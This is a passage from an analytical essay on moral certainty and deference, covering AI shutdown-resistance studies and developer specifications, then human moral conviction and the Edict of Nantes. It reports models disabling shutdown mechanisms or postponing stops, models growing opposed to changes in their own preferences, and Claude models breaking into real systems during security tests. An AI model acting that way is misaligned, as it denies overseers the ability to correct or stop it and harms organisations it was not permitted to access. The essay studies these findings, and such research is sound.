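A system could use disagreement among models to decide when to ask people. *Wrong Together* (2026) tests this with language models that simulate human users, sending the comparisons on which they disagree most to real people. Disagreement predicted errors in comparisons well, but it was less reliable for errors in absolute levels. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and a bias they all share can cancel out of a comparison but not out of a level. If every model overstated support for draining the marsh by the same amount, the models would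 agree and the system would have no reason to check with the residents.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal such an error. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if the answer really were that much better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, which may be hard to find for questions about values. When Afrin and Shihab checked their judges against two outside models, the two models' rankings had a correlation with each other of 0.42 on maths questions. On open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one model ranked highly were ones the other tended to rank lower.

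## Language models, their confidence about values and what restrains them

Language models trained on such scores differ greatly from the agents in the formal arguments. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and has no explicit list of moral views with a credence in each. When researchers call a model confident about values, they may mean that it gives the same answer every time, that its answers express certainty, or that its answers don't change when someone argues with it or tries to retrain it.

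A model's consistency, its stated confidence and its resistance to objections may not match. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times whether to drain the marsh for farmland, and it chooses farmland 98 times. It may still say it is only 60% sure, and it may switch to the marsh as soon as the user objects. A model that always gives its most likely answer would choose farmland every time, even if it favoured farmland by only 51 to 49.

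### How training narrows the answers

Training on human preferences can turn a mild preference among people into near-uniform answers from a model. Besides rewarding high scores, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this trade-off, the best odds of giving one answer rather than another are

(original odds) × exp(difference in reward ÷ strength of the penalty).

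Suppose 60% of raters prefer the farmland answer. A standard reward model turns this into a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the language model was evenly split before training and the penalty strength is 0.1, its new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. It now answers "farmland" 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters disagree and it has received no new evidence about the marsh.

Real training may not reach this optimum, but researchers have found narrowing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many language models the same open-ended requests. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models produced strikingly similar answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) examined opinions more directly, using survey questions that people around the world had answered. Models generally matched the spread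 of human answers less well after this kind of training than before it.

Neither result means that the models became convinced of anything, but narrow answers can still underrepresent a minority view. If a designer used the farmland model's answers to allocate population seats in a moral parliament, the 40% of raters who disagreed would get two seats in 100.

### Preferences that grow more coherent

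Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models chose more consistently. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to also prefer A to C. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. More capable models would be harder to correct if they acted on those answers.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys can reliably measure a model's cultural values. The models' apparent preferences changed with the question format, and their answers to some cultural questions poorly predicted their answers to others. A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference, because the model cannot answer that it has none. The models in both studies are also now well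 behind the best available.

Few tests measure caution directly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Only three examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information, which it must be able to do if it is to ask before answering. Most tests present a fixed case and accept a single reply, so the model can't ask anything. Another 28 papers checked whether a model's judgements were consistent, and 13 checked whether users could steer it towards a different moral outlook.

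In 52 of the papers, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, often from a crowd or a panel of experts. In only 10 did they check whether a verdict fell within the range reasonable people might accept. A model that looked for a compromise between two defensible views could therefore do badly on most of these tests. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them, so researchers also need to observe its behaviour.

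### What happens when someone tells an agent to stop

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to, and the rate reached 97% in one setting. The rate also depended on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it in the prompt, which is hard to explain if the models were defending settled values.

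*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more varied work. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, who proposed training agents to ignore how long they are likely to run. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents partway through a task and observed how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

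They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard tests of programming and command-line work, and SWE-chat contains recordings of real developers working with coding agents. They inserted each of six versions of the request at each of ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The first four columns of results below give the share of responses in which the model failed to stop. The last column gives the number of times, out of 32, that a model stopped because of a fake request hidden in its data.

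| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
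| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When the models could check the signature, they failed to stop in about 2% of all tests. At that rate, an operator who told 1,000 agents to stop would expect about 20 not to comply at first.

The reasons the models gave were mostly about the task or the request. In 26% to 34% of failures, depending on the collection, the model put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly complete. Some models treated a shutdown request as a deadline. When told that the token budget was nearly gone and that it must stop immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, models failed to stop more often near the end of a task (1.2% of the time) than near the start (0.3%), and they also claimed more often that the work was nearly finished.

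In all three collections, models were also most likely to stop when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. On SWE-chat, they ignored 0.3% of these messages, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. This is what one would expect if the models were mainly trying to finish the job, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But the cancellation message didn't order the model to terminate, so a model trying to keep running would also have had less reason to resist it.

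Other failures came from doubt about who was asking. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 39% of failures. Most of these cases involved Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. Without a signature check, most models failed to stop far more often, and Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23%. Doubt that an order is genuine gives an agent a reason not to defer, unlike doubt about values, which can make deferring more reasonable. Models that almost always obeyed unsigned requests were also easy to fool, and Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests.

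Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 61% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than defiance, since the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone in 18.5% of SWE-chat failures with a recorded reason.

The stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Biyani and colleagues had another AI model classify them, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason. Still, none of the main categories involves a moral view that the model had settled on. The effect on the operator may be the same, because an agent determined to finish a task also treats stopping as a loss. However, the remedies differ, because a signature check or a clearer instruction can help with doubt and confusion but would not persuade an agent that was sure it knew better.

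### Confidence about facts

A system can also lose its caution because it is wrong about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

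A model can believe that breaking into a real company is wrong and still do it if it thinks the company is fictional. Suppose a break-in scores 10 if the target is simulated and −2,000 if it is real, while stopping scores 0. If the model is 99% sure it is in a simulation, the break-in has an expected score of about −10, which is worse than stopping. At 99.9%, the expected score is about +8, which is better than stopping. The model's values are the same in both cases, and more doubt about them would not help much, because almost any moral view permits an attack on a company that doesn't exist.

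The models' values can't be ruled out as a cause, though. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If a model believed in the simulation partly because the belief allowed it to finish its task, its confidence about the facts came partly from its goal. Anthropic also applies this diagnosis to an incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection can't be the explanation.

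OpenAI has a rule for this kind of error in its Model Spec, its public description of how its GPT models should behave. GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model that followed this rule would count the 2,000-point loss in full, however sure it was that the target was simulated. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since a model's intended effects can be just as real.

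### What developers want from a model that is sure

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's main statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and it plays a large part in Claude's training. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence across different views instead of adopting one fixed theory. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, emphasises practical judgement, including in cases of moral uncertainty and disagreement.

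For now, Anthropic wants Claude to give human oversight priority over its broader ethical principles. Claude should not undermine that oversight even when its other values seem to require it, and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Anthropic's reasons are that Claude may have flawed values, may make ethical mistakes, or may be persuaded by someone that harmful behaviour is justified. Claude could be completely confident in any of these situations, so Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's uncertainty to keep it open to correction. Anthropic's own doubt about Claude justifies the deference, and that doubt doesn't have to shrink when Claude becomes more certain.

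Deference in this sense is narrower than obedience. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes it as not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude, including decisions to shut it down, withdraw it or train a new model. Carlsmith helped write the constitution but gives only personal views in the talk. Claude may still object openly or refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. If Claude were running the valley and were certain that draining the marsh was wrong, it could refuse to design the drains, but it could not secretly spoil the design or prevent the council from replacing it with another system.

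This ranking resembles Nayebi's formal design, in which deference outweighs the task. But Nayebi can calculate whether the weights in that design are large enough. Anthropic has to train its ranking into a neural network, and it acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that had no such goal of its own would have fewer moral conclusions to act on, however confident it became.

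A language model still needs to judge what people want. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A model could become very sure of what a user would want after more thought. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone about to send an angry email that they may later regret. GPT can mention that they may regret it and help them reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made.

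By contrast, if the robot in the off-switch game were certain that the user would regret the email, and thought the user might send it anyway, it would do best to block it. OpenAI's rule stops GPT from doing this even when its prediction is accurate, because the choice belongs to the user. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI.

The new Spec includes all three kinds of caution. If a request is ambiguous, GPT should try to satisfy every plausible reading, which is a form of compromise. If it suspects that the user would not endorse the request on reflection, it should check first. It should also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any disagreement it has with people's decisions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site on AI, notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour. OpenAI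 acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully match it.

Mowshowitz complains more specifically that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. In one such case, a model is confident, perhaps correctly, that its overseers are about to make a terrible mistake. A model that has seen only easy examples might learn to accept correction without learning that this applies even when the correction looks disastrous.

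### Objections to this kind of deference

A commenter on a forum post about *Claude's new constitution* says several people they know prefer OpenAI's strategy to Anthropic's. These people worry that Anthropic is giving its models long-term goals, which makes it easier for a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions may have no such goal that would give it a reason to disobey them.

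The shutdown tests neither support this worry nor rule it out. With a signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both stopped almost every time, but the agents were doing ordinary programming and stopping required no moral sacrifice. Testing the critics' claim would require a model convinced that obeying will cause serious harm, and a comparison of models with and without long-term goals. The tests do show that a model can resist without believing that resistance serves a greater good, because some put finishing a piece of code ahead of obeying a genuine order to stop.

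Another objection is that deference can't replace moral judgement because it depends on it. A model that must not manipulate its overseers needs some idea of what manipulation is. For a very persuasive AI, the line between informing people and manipulating them may be as hard to define as good values are. An overseer who uses the AI to change both the AI and themselves could also go wrong gradually, and a model that only followed orders would help with every step.

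Defenders of deference reply that the problem is more manageable for today's agents. Following legitimate instructions and not interfering with retraining are fairly simple requirements, and a model can meet the second by doing nothing. Deference also lets people correct a model if they get its values wrong. Suppose a company trains its models never to write erotica, and a much more powerful successor concludes that human sexuality is itself immoral. If that successor accepts correction, people can still stop it from acting on its conclusion.

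Other critics think deference to a developer or government is the wrong aim even if it works. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and this has somewhat limited what they could do. AI systems that reliably obeyed would remove that limit. The people in control might be certain of their own values, and nobody else would have enough power to make them compromise. Claude's freedom to refuse partly answers this objection, but not if the same people can retrain Claude until it agrees, since Claude is not supposed to resist retraining.

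Some who raise this objection would rather have AI protect the conditions for continued moral debate, such as a variety of independent people and institutions and a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Within those limits, the AI would spread its credence over many moral views and adjust that credence no more than new arguments and experiences require. For example, suppose it gives three views equal credence, and a new argument shows only that the first deserves at least 60%. It would move to 60%, 20% and 20%, keeping the other two equal.

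This rule would prevent the AI from becoming confident without a reason, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a reason. But if later arguments required 99% credence in the first view, the other two would lose nearly all their influence, as they would in a credence-weighted parliament. The AI's restraint would then depend mainly on the fixed limits and on whether anyone still had the power to enforce them.

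## People and institutions under moral certainty

Psychologists have studied how people behave when they are sure they are right, mostly by measuring "moral conviction", a person's sense that their view on an issue reflects their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers usually ask people how closely their feelings about the issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

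Moral conviction differs from certainty. Someone can be certain that a bridge will hold without seeing that as a moral question, and can see abortion as a moral question while feeling unsure of the answer. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as separate and warns against using one to measure the other. But people tend to regard their moral convictions as facts. Across 21 issues, the correlation between moral conviction and believing that one's position is objectively true was 0.50, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Studies of moral conviction are therefore useful but indirect evidence about certainty.

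### Conviction and deference

In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld an Oregon law that lets doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) used the case to test whether people defer to a court they consider legitimate. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide predicted their reaction to the ruling better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. Opponents with strong convictions thought the ruling unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it fair and binding. Researchers later got the same result with the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

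The assisted suicide ruling also changed how legitimate people considered the Court, according to *Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018). Perceived legitimacy rose among people with strong moral convictions in favour of assisted suicide and fell among those with strong moral convictions against it. People who judge a court by whether its rulings match their own views aren't really deferring to it.

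People with strongly religious views on assisted suicide opposed the ruling, but their opinion of the Court's legitimacy didn't change. In a survey of 727 Americans before the ruling, people who were more religious trusted the Court more to decide the issue, while those with stronger moral convictions trusted it less. Religious people may defer more because their beliefs often include a duty to obey an authority. If so, people can hold a firm view and still defer when deference is part of what they believe. Designers hope to achieve the same thing by ranking deference above an AI's task.

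An older experiment came closer to testing certainty itself. Participants read about a defendant who was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or possibly either. The defendant was either killed by vigilantes or executed after a fair trial. Participants thought the death was fairer after a trial when guilt was unclear, but not when they were sure the defendant was guilty or innocent.

### Conviction and compromise

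Moral conviction also makes people less willing to compromise, though the measured effects are modest. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) examined this in several groups of Americans. In one test, 214 students and 413 online workers gave their views on issues such as Social Security and same-sex marriage, then rated a possible compromise on each. Approval was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale at the highest level of moral conviction than at the lowest, after controlling for how extreme their views were, how important they found the issue and how much it affected them. Having an extreme view lowered approval somewhat more, by about 1.1 to 1.2 points.

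In a national survey of about 1,300 people, Ryan also offered respondents up to $4, but only if a group that opposed their view on Social Security received money too. When that group was the conservative Tea Party Patriots, 65% took nothing, compared with 44% when it was the Progressive Change Campaign Committee. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to refuse the money, but this link was uncertain (p-values between 0.05 and 0.08).

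These surveys compare people and issues that already differ in moral conviction, so they can't establish that strengthening someone's moral conviction would make them less willing to compromise. Skitka and colleagues describe similar results from economic games adapted to represent political disputes. People with moral convictions bargained more aggressively against opponents and compromised less.

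Outside restraint on an AI system depends on people with strong moral convictions. An analysis of 21 data sets with 39,085 cases found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote and take part in activism, to the same degree on the left and the right. They are also harder for a majority to sway. In the valley, residents who will make sacrifices to protect the marsh are a stronger check on the system than residents who would give it up for a small payment.

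### Confidence and asking

There is less evidence on whether moral conviction stops people asking. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes a French study in which people judged whether headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. They could then pay a small fee to see evidence that confirmed or debunked each headline. They wanted the evidence more when they were less confident, as the theory of asking first predicts. But their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, so they often passed up evidence when they needed it.

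Confidence may be a problem mainly when it doesn't track accuracy. Psychologists can measure how well it does with a non-political task in which people say which of two fields contains more dots, then rate how sure they are. Those whose ratings are a poor guide to their accuracy tend to be more dogmatic about politics. Decety and colleagues say it is unclear whether poor self-assessment leads to rigid convictions, convictions impair self-assessment, or something else causes both. They also leave open whether people avoid information more when it challenges a moral conviction.

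Even people who look at the evidence may misread it. In seven online experiments with 3,570 participants in France, people more committed to gender equality were more persuaded by research reporting hiring discrimination in academia. They were also more likely to infer discrimination against women when the evidence pointed the other way.

### When doubt makes people more extreme

Doubt doesn't always make people more moderate. In his uncertainty-identity theory, the psychologist Michael Hogg argues that people who feel unsure about who they are look for groups that will tell them. A group with clear boundaries, strict rules and a strong leader does this better than a loose or tolerant one, so self-doubt can make an extreme group more attractive.

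In *The Solace of Radicalism* (2010), Hogg, Meehan and Farquharson tested whether people who feel uncertain about themselves are drawn to radical groups. They led Australian students to feel more or less uncertain, then described a campus group as either moderate or radical. The more uncertain students identified more strongly with the radical group and were more willing to act on its behalf.

A person may join a strict movement because she is unsure about herself, then become certain of its moral views and, as a result, less willing to compromise. This is compatible with the evidence on moral conviction, because her initial doubt was about herself rather than about values. In the formal models, an answer has value only if it could improve a decision, but people sometimes want an answer for its own sake and may be satisfied with a simple, wrong one.

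### Toleration based on doubt

The best-known argument linking toleration to doubt comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong about it. He gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history. Marcus Aurelius sincerely believed that Christianity would tear Roman society apart, and he allowed its persecution. Mill argued that if someone so able could be wrong, later rulers shouldn't treat their own certainty as proof.

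A simple version of this argument fails once the ruler is confident enough. Suppose allowing a false teaching loses 1 point and suppressing a true one loses 50. A ruler who is more than about 98% sure the teaching is false will suppress it, for the same reason the valley system drains the marsh.

Mill accepted that governments must act on their beliefs, but said that we are entitled to rely on a belief only if others remain free to refute it. He wrote that even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody could question it. A ruler who silences critics therefore removes part of the reason for being confident. Mill's argument protects the critics' freedom to speak, but it doesn't require the ruler to compromise with them or obey them. It is also weaker if the ruler thinks the critics have nothing new to say, much as an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence.

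A ruler can accept some arguments for toleration while remaining sure of her own faith. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, argued in 1686 that if the true church may use force, every church will use it, because each believes itself to be the true one. His argument appeals most to someone who might one day be on the losing side, though, and a ruler who never expects to lose may claim an exception for the true church.

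Doubt does not always lead to toleration. A sceptic who thinks no religion can prove its claims might still want the state to impose a single religion to keep the peace.

### Restraint based on opposing power

James Madison's argument for dividing power in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, does not depend on moral doubt. Madison assumed that people in office would be ambitious and would try to extend their power. He wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal motives for using them. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he approved of dividing it into two houses and giving the president a veto. The states and the federal government would also check each other.

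Madison applied the same reasoning to religion, arguing that a minority is safer in a country with many sects because a majority is then less likely to unite against it. This protection works even if every sect is certain of its own doctrine. He had less faith in written limits alone, which he called "parchment barriers" in *Federalist* 48.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the separate powers staying separate. If one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, its members may have more reason to help one another than to defend their own branch. A country with one large faith and one small one also lacks the variety of faiths that Madison relied on.

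### A truce or a shared principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes two ways people with opposed beliefs can live under the same rules. In one, a modus vivendi, each side keeps to the terms because breaking them would leave it worse off. Rawls compares this to a treaty between two states that would each pursue their aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. The compromise that two morally certain parties reach in the valley is a modus vivendi, since either will fight once its chance of winning is high enough.

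In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules for its own moral reasons. A Catholic might support a law protecting religious freedom because she believes God wants faith to be free, and a Protestant might support it because she believes each person must answer for her own conscience. Neither has to doubt her religion or agree with the other's reasons. Rawls's test is whether each side would keep supporting the rules if it became dominant.

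The difference can be small in the valley example. A side that counted breaking the agreement as a loss of 0.2 in itself would gain nothing by fighting, even if it were sure to win. But this loss, like the losses from fighting, matters less if the side comes to value victory more.

Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into a consensus. People may first accept toleration because they are tired of war, then come to value it as they see that it works, and then adjust their other beliefs to fit. This is plausible, but the change is hard to observe, because as long as neither side can win, people who are waiting for their chance will obey the same rules as people who have come to believe in toleration.

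Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. In France, one such settlement broke down when the balance of power changed.

### The Edict of Nantes

French Catholics and Protestants fought a series of civil wars from 1562 to 1598. The crown repeatedly made peace by granting the Protestants limited rights, and the terms were usually better when the Protestants were stronger militarily. In 1573, a year after Catholics had killed thousands of Protestants in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, the crown allowed public Protestant worship in only three towns. In 1576, when a Protestant army backed by the king's brother was threatening Paris, the crown allowed Protestant worship almost everywhere outside Paris and the court. It also gave the Protestants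 eight fortified towns.

Henry IV, a Protestant until he converted to Catholicism in 1593, issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598. It gave Protestants freedom of conscience throughout France, the right to worship in specified places, and access to public office, schools and universities. Catholicism remained the official religion. Protestants still had to pay tithes to the Catholic Church and could not hold services in Paris.

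Neither Catholics nor Protestants had become less certain by the time of the Edict of Nantes in 1598. Many Catholics still hoped for a single faith, and Protestants wanted full equality. Pope Clement VIII said of the edict, "This crucifies me." The high court in Paris delayed it for ten months, and the one in Rouen registered it without reservations only in 1609.

Henry declared the edict "perpetual and irrevocable" in its main text, but the Protestants did not rely on that promise alone. In separate documents, he let them keep fortified towns such as La Rochelle and agreed to pay 180,000 écus a year towards their upkeep. Royal troops could not protect Protestants everywhere, so Protestants had to be able to defend themselves. But Henry granted these military rights for only eight years at a time, and the crown renewed them in 1606 and 1611.

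| Year | What changed | Protestant strongholds | Protestant worship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1598 | Henry IV issued the edict | Many, some with royal funding | Legal in specified places |
| 1622 | A Protestant revolt ended in a treaty | La Rochelle and Montauban only | Still legal |
| 1626 | A second revolt ended | La Rochelle had to give up its war fleet | Still legal |
| 1629 | The crown defeated a third revolt | None | Still legal |
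| 1685 | Louis XIV revoked the edict | None | Illegal |

The strongholds protected the Protestants but also gave the crown a reason to attack them, because armed towns could rebel. Montauban held out against Louis XIII in 1621. It surrendered without a fight in August 1629, after La Rochelle had fallen to a fourteen-month siege and the crown had captured other Protestant towns. The peace of 1629 let Protestants keep their freedom of worship but took away their military and political rights.

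French Protestants kept their religious rights for another 56 years after losing their army. For part of that time, France was fighting the Catholic Habsburgs alongside Protestant allies, and most French Protestants stayed loyal to the crown during the mid-century civil wars. The crown therefore had reasons to leave them alone even though it no longer feared them. But their toleration depended on the crown's interests, and they could do little if the king changed his mind.

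Louis XIV gradually removed the protections that the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants. After he took personal control of the government in 1661, his officials read the edict as narrowly as they could and demolished many Protestant churches. From 1681 they lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to force the families to convert. When Louis revoked the edict in October 1685, he argued that the country no longer needed it because most Protestants had already become Catholics, though his own government had forced many of those conversions.

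The new law gave Protestant ministers two weeks to convert or leave and forbade other Protestants to emigrate. Many fled anyway. Estimates run as high as 400,000, though many historians put the number closer to 200,000. France lost skilled workers to its rivals and made its Protestant neighbours more hostile, but these consequences came too late to protect the Protestants who had stayed. The crown did not restore legal recognition to them until 1787.

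The toleration of French Protestants that began in 1598 fits Rawls's description of a modus vivendi. It began while both sides were certain of their beliefs and lasted for decades, but it had no secure basis once one side could no longer resist. A single case can't show how much the balance of power mattered, because other things also changed, including the king's personality and his foreign policy. Still, French Protestants today are a small minority with no fortified towns, and their rights are secure. Most other French people now support religious freedom on principle, which few did in 1598.

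### How far the comparison reaches

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in the sense that matters for peace, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Madison's system and the Edict of Nantes both depended on something like this equality. The Protestants were a minority, but they had the same weapons as the Catholics and commanders of similar ability. A much more capable AI system might have no such reason to fear people.

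In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we should treat them gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice, which he believed arose because people gain from respecting one another's property. If AI systems became far stronger than people, we would be the weaker creatures in Hume's example, and our treatment would depend on whether the systems cared about us.

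Human rulers also depend on their subjects. When Louis XIV persecuted Protestants, France lost weavers, soldiers and merchants to other countries. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, AI could remove this dependence by making human work unnecessary.

Death also limits people's power, though not always helpfully. Henry IV's protection of the Protestants was insecure after his assassination in 1610, and his grandson ended it. But a persecuting ruler also dies, and the next may be less certain or hold different views. An AI system could keep the same values indefinitely or copy them into new systems, so people could not count on a successor to correct its mistakes.

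The psychological evidence may not fully apply to AI systems. Moral conviction in people comes with anger, pride and a sense of obligation, and Skitka and colleagues report that anger at an unwelcome outcome partly explains why people call it unfair. An AI system could assign a probability of 99.9% to a moral view without any such reaction. It might then be easier to bargain with than an equally certain person, or it might abandon a compromise more readily because it felt no loyalty to the agreement and no fatigue from the dispute.

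An AI system that supported human freedom because it valued it would do so even if people were too weak to enforce it. Developers can try to train such values directly, an option that kings did not have with rival churches. But while people can still correct the system, it may behave well either because it values freedom or because people have the power to correct it, a distinction Rawls drew. The surest test would be to see how the system behaves once nobody can stop it, but a bad result would then come too late to act on.
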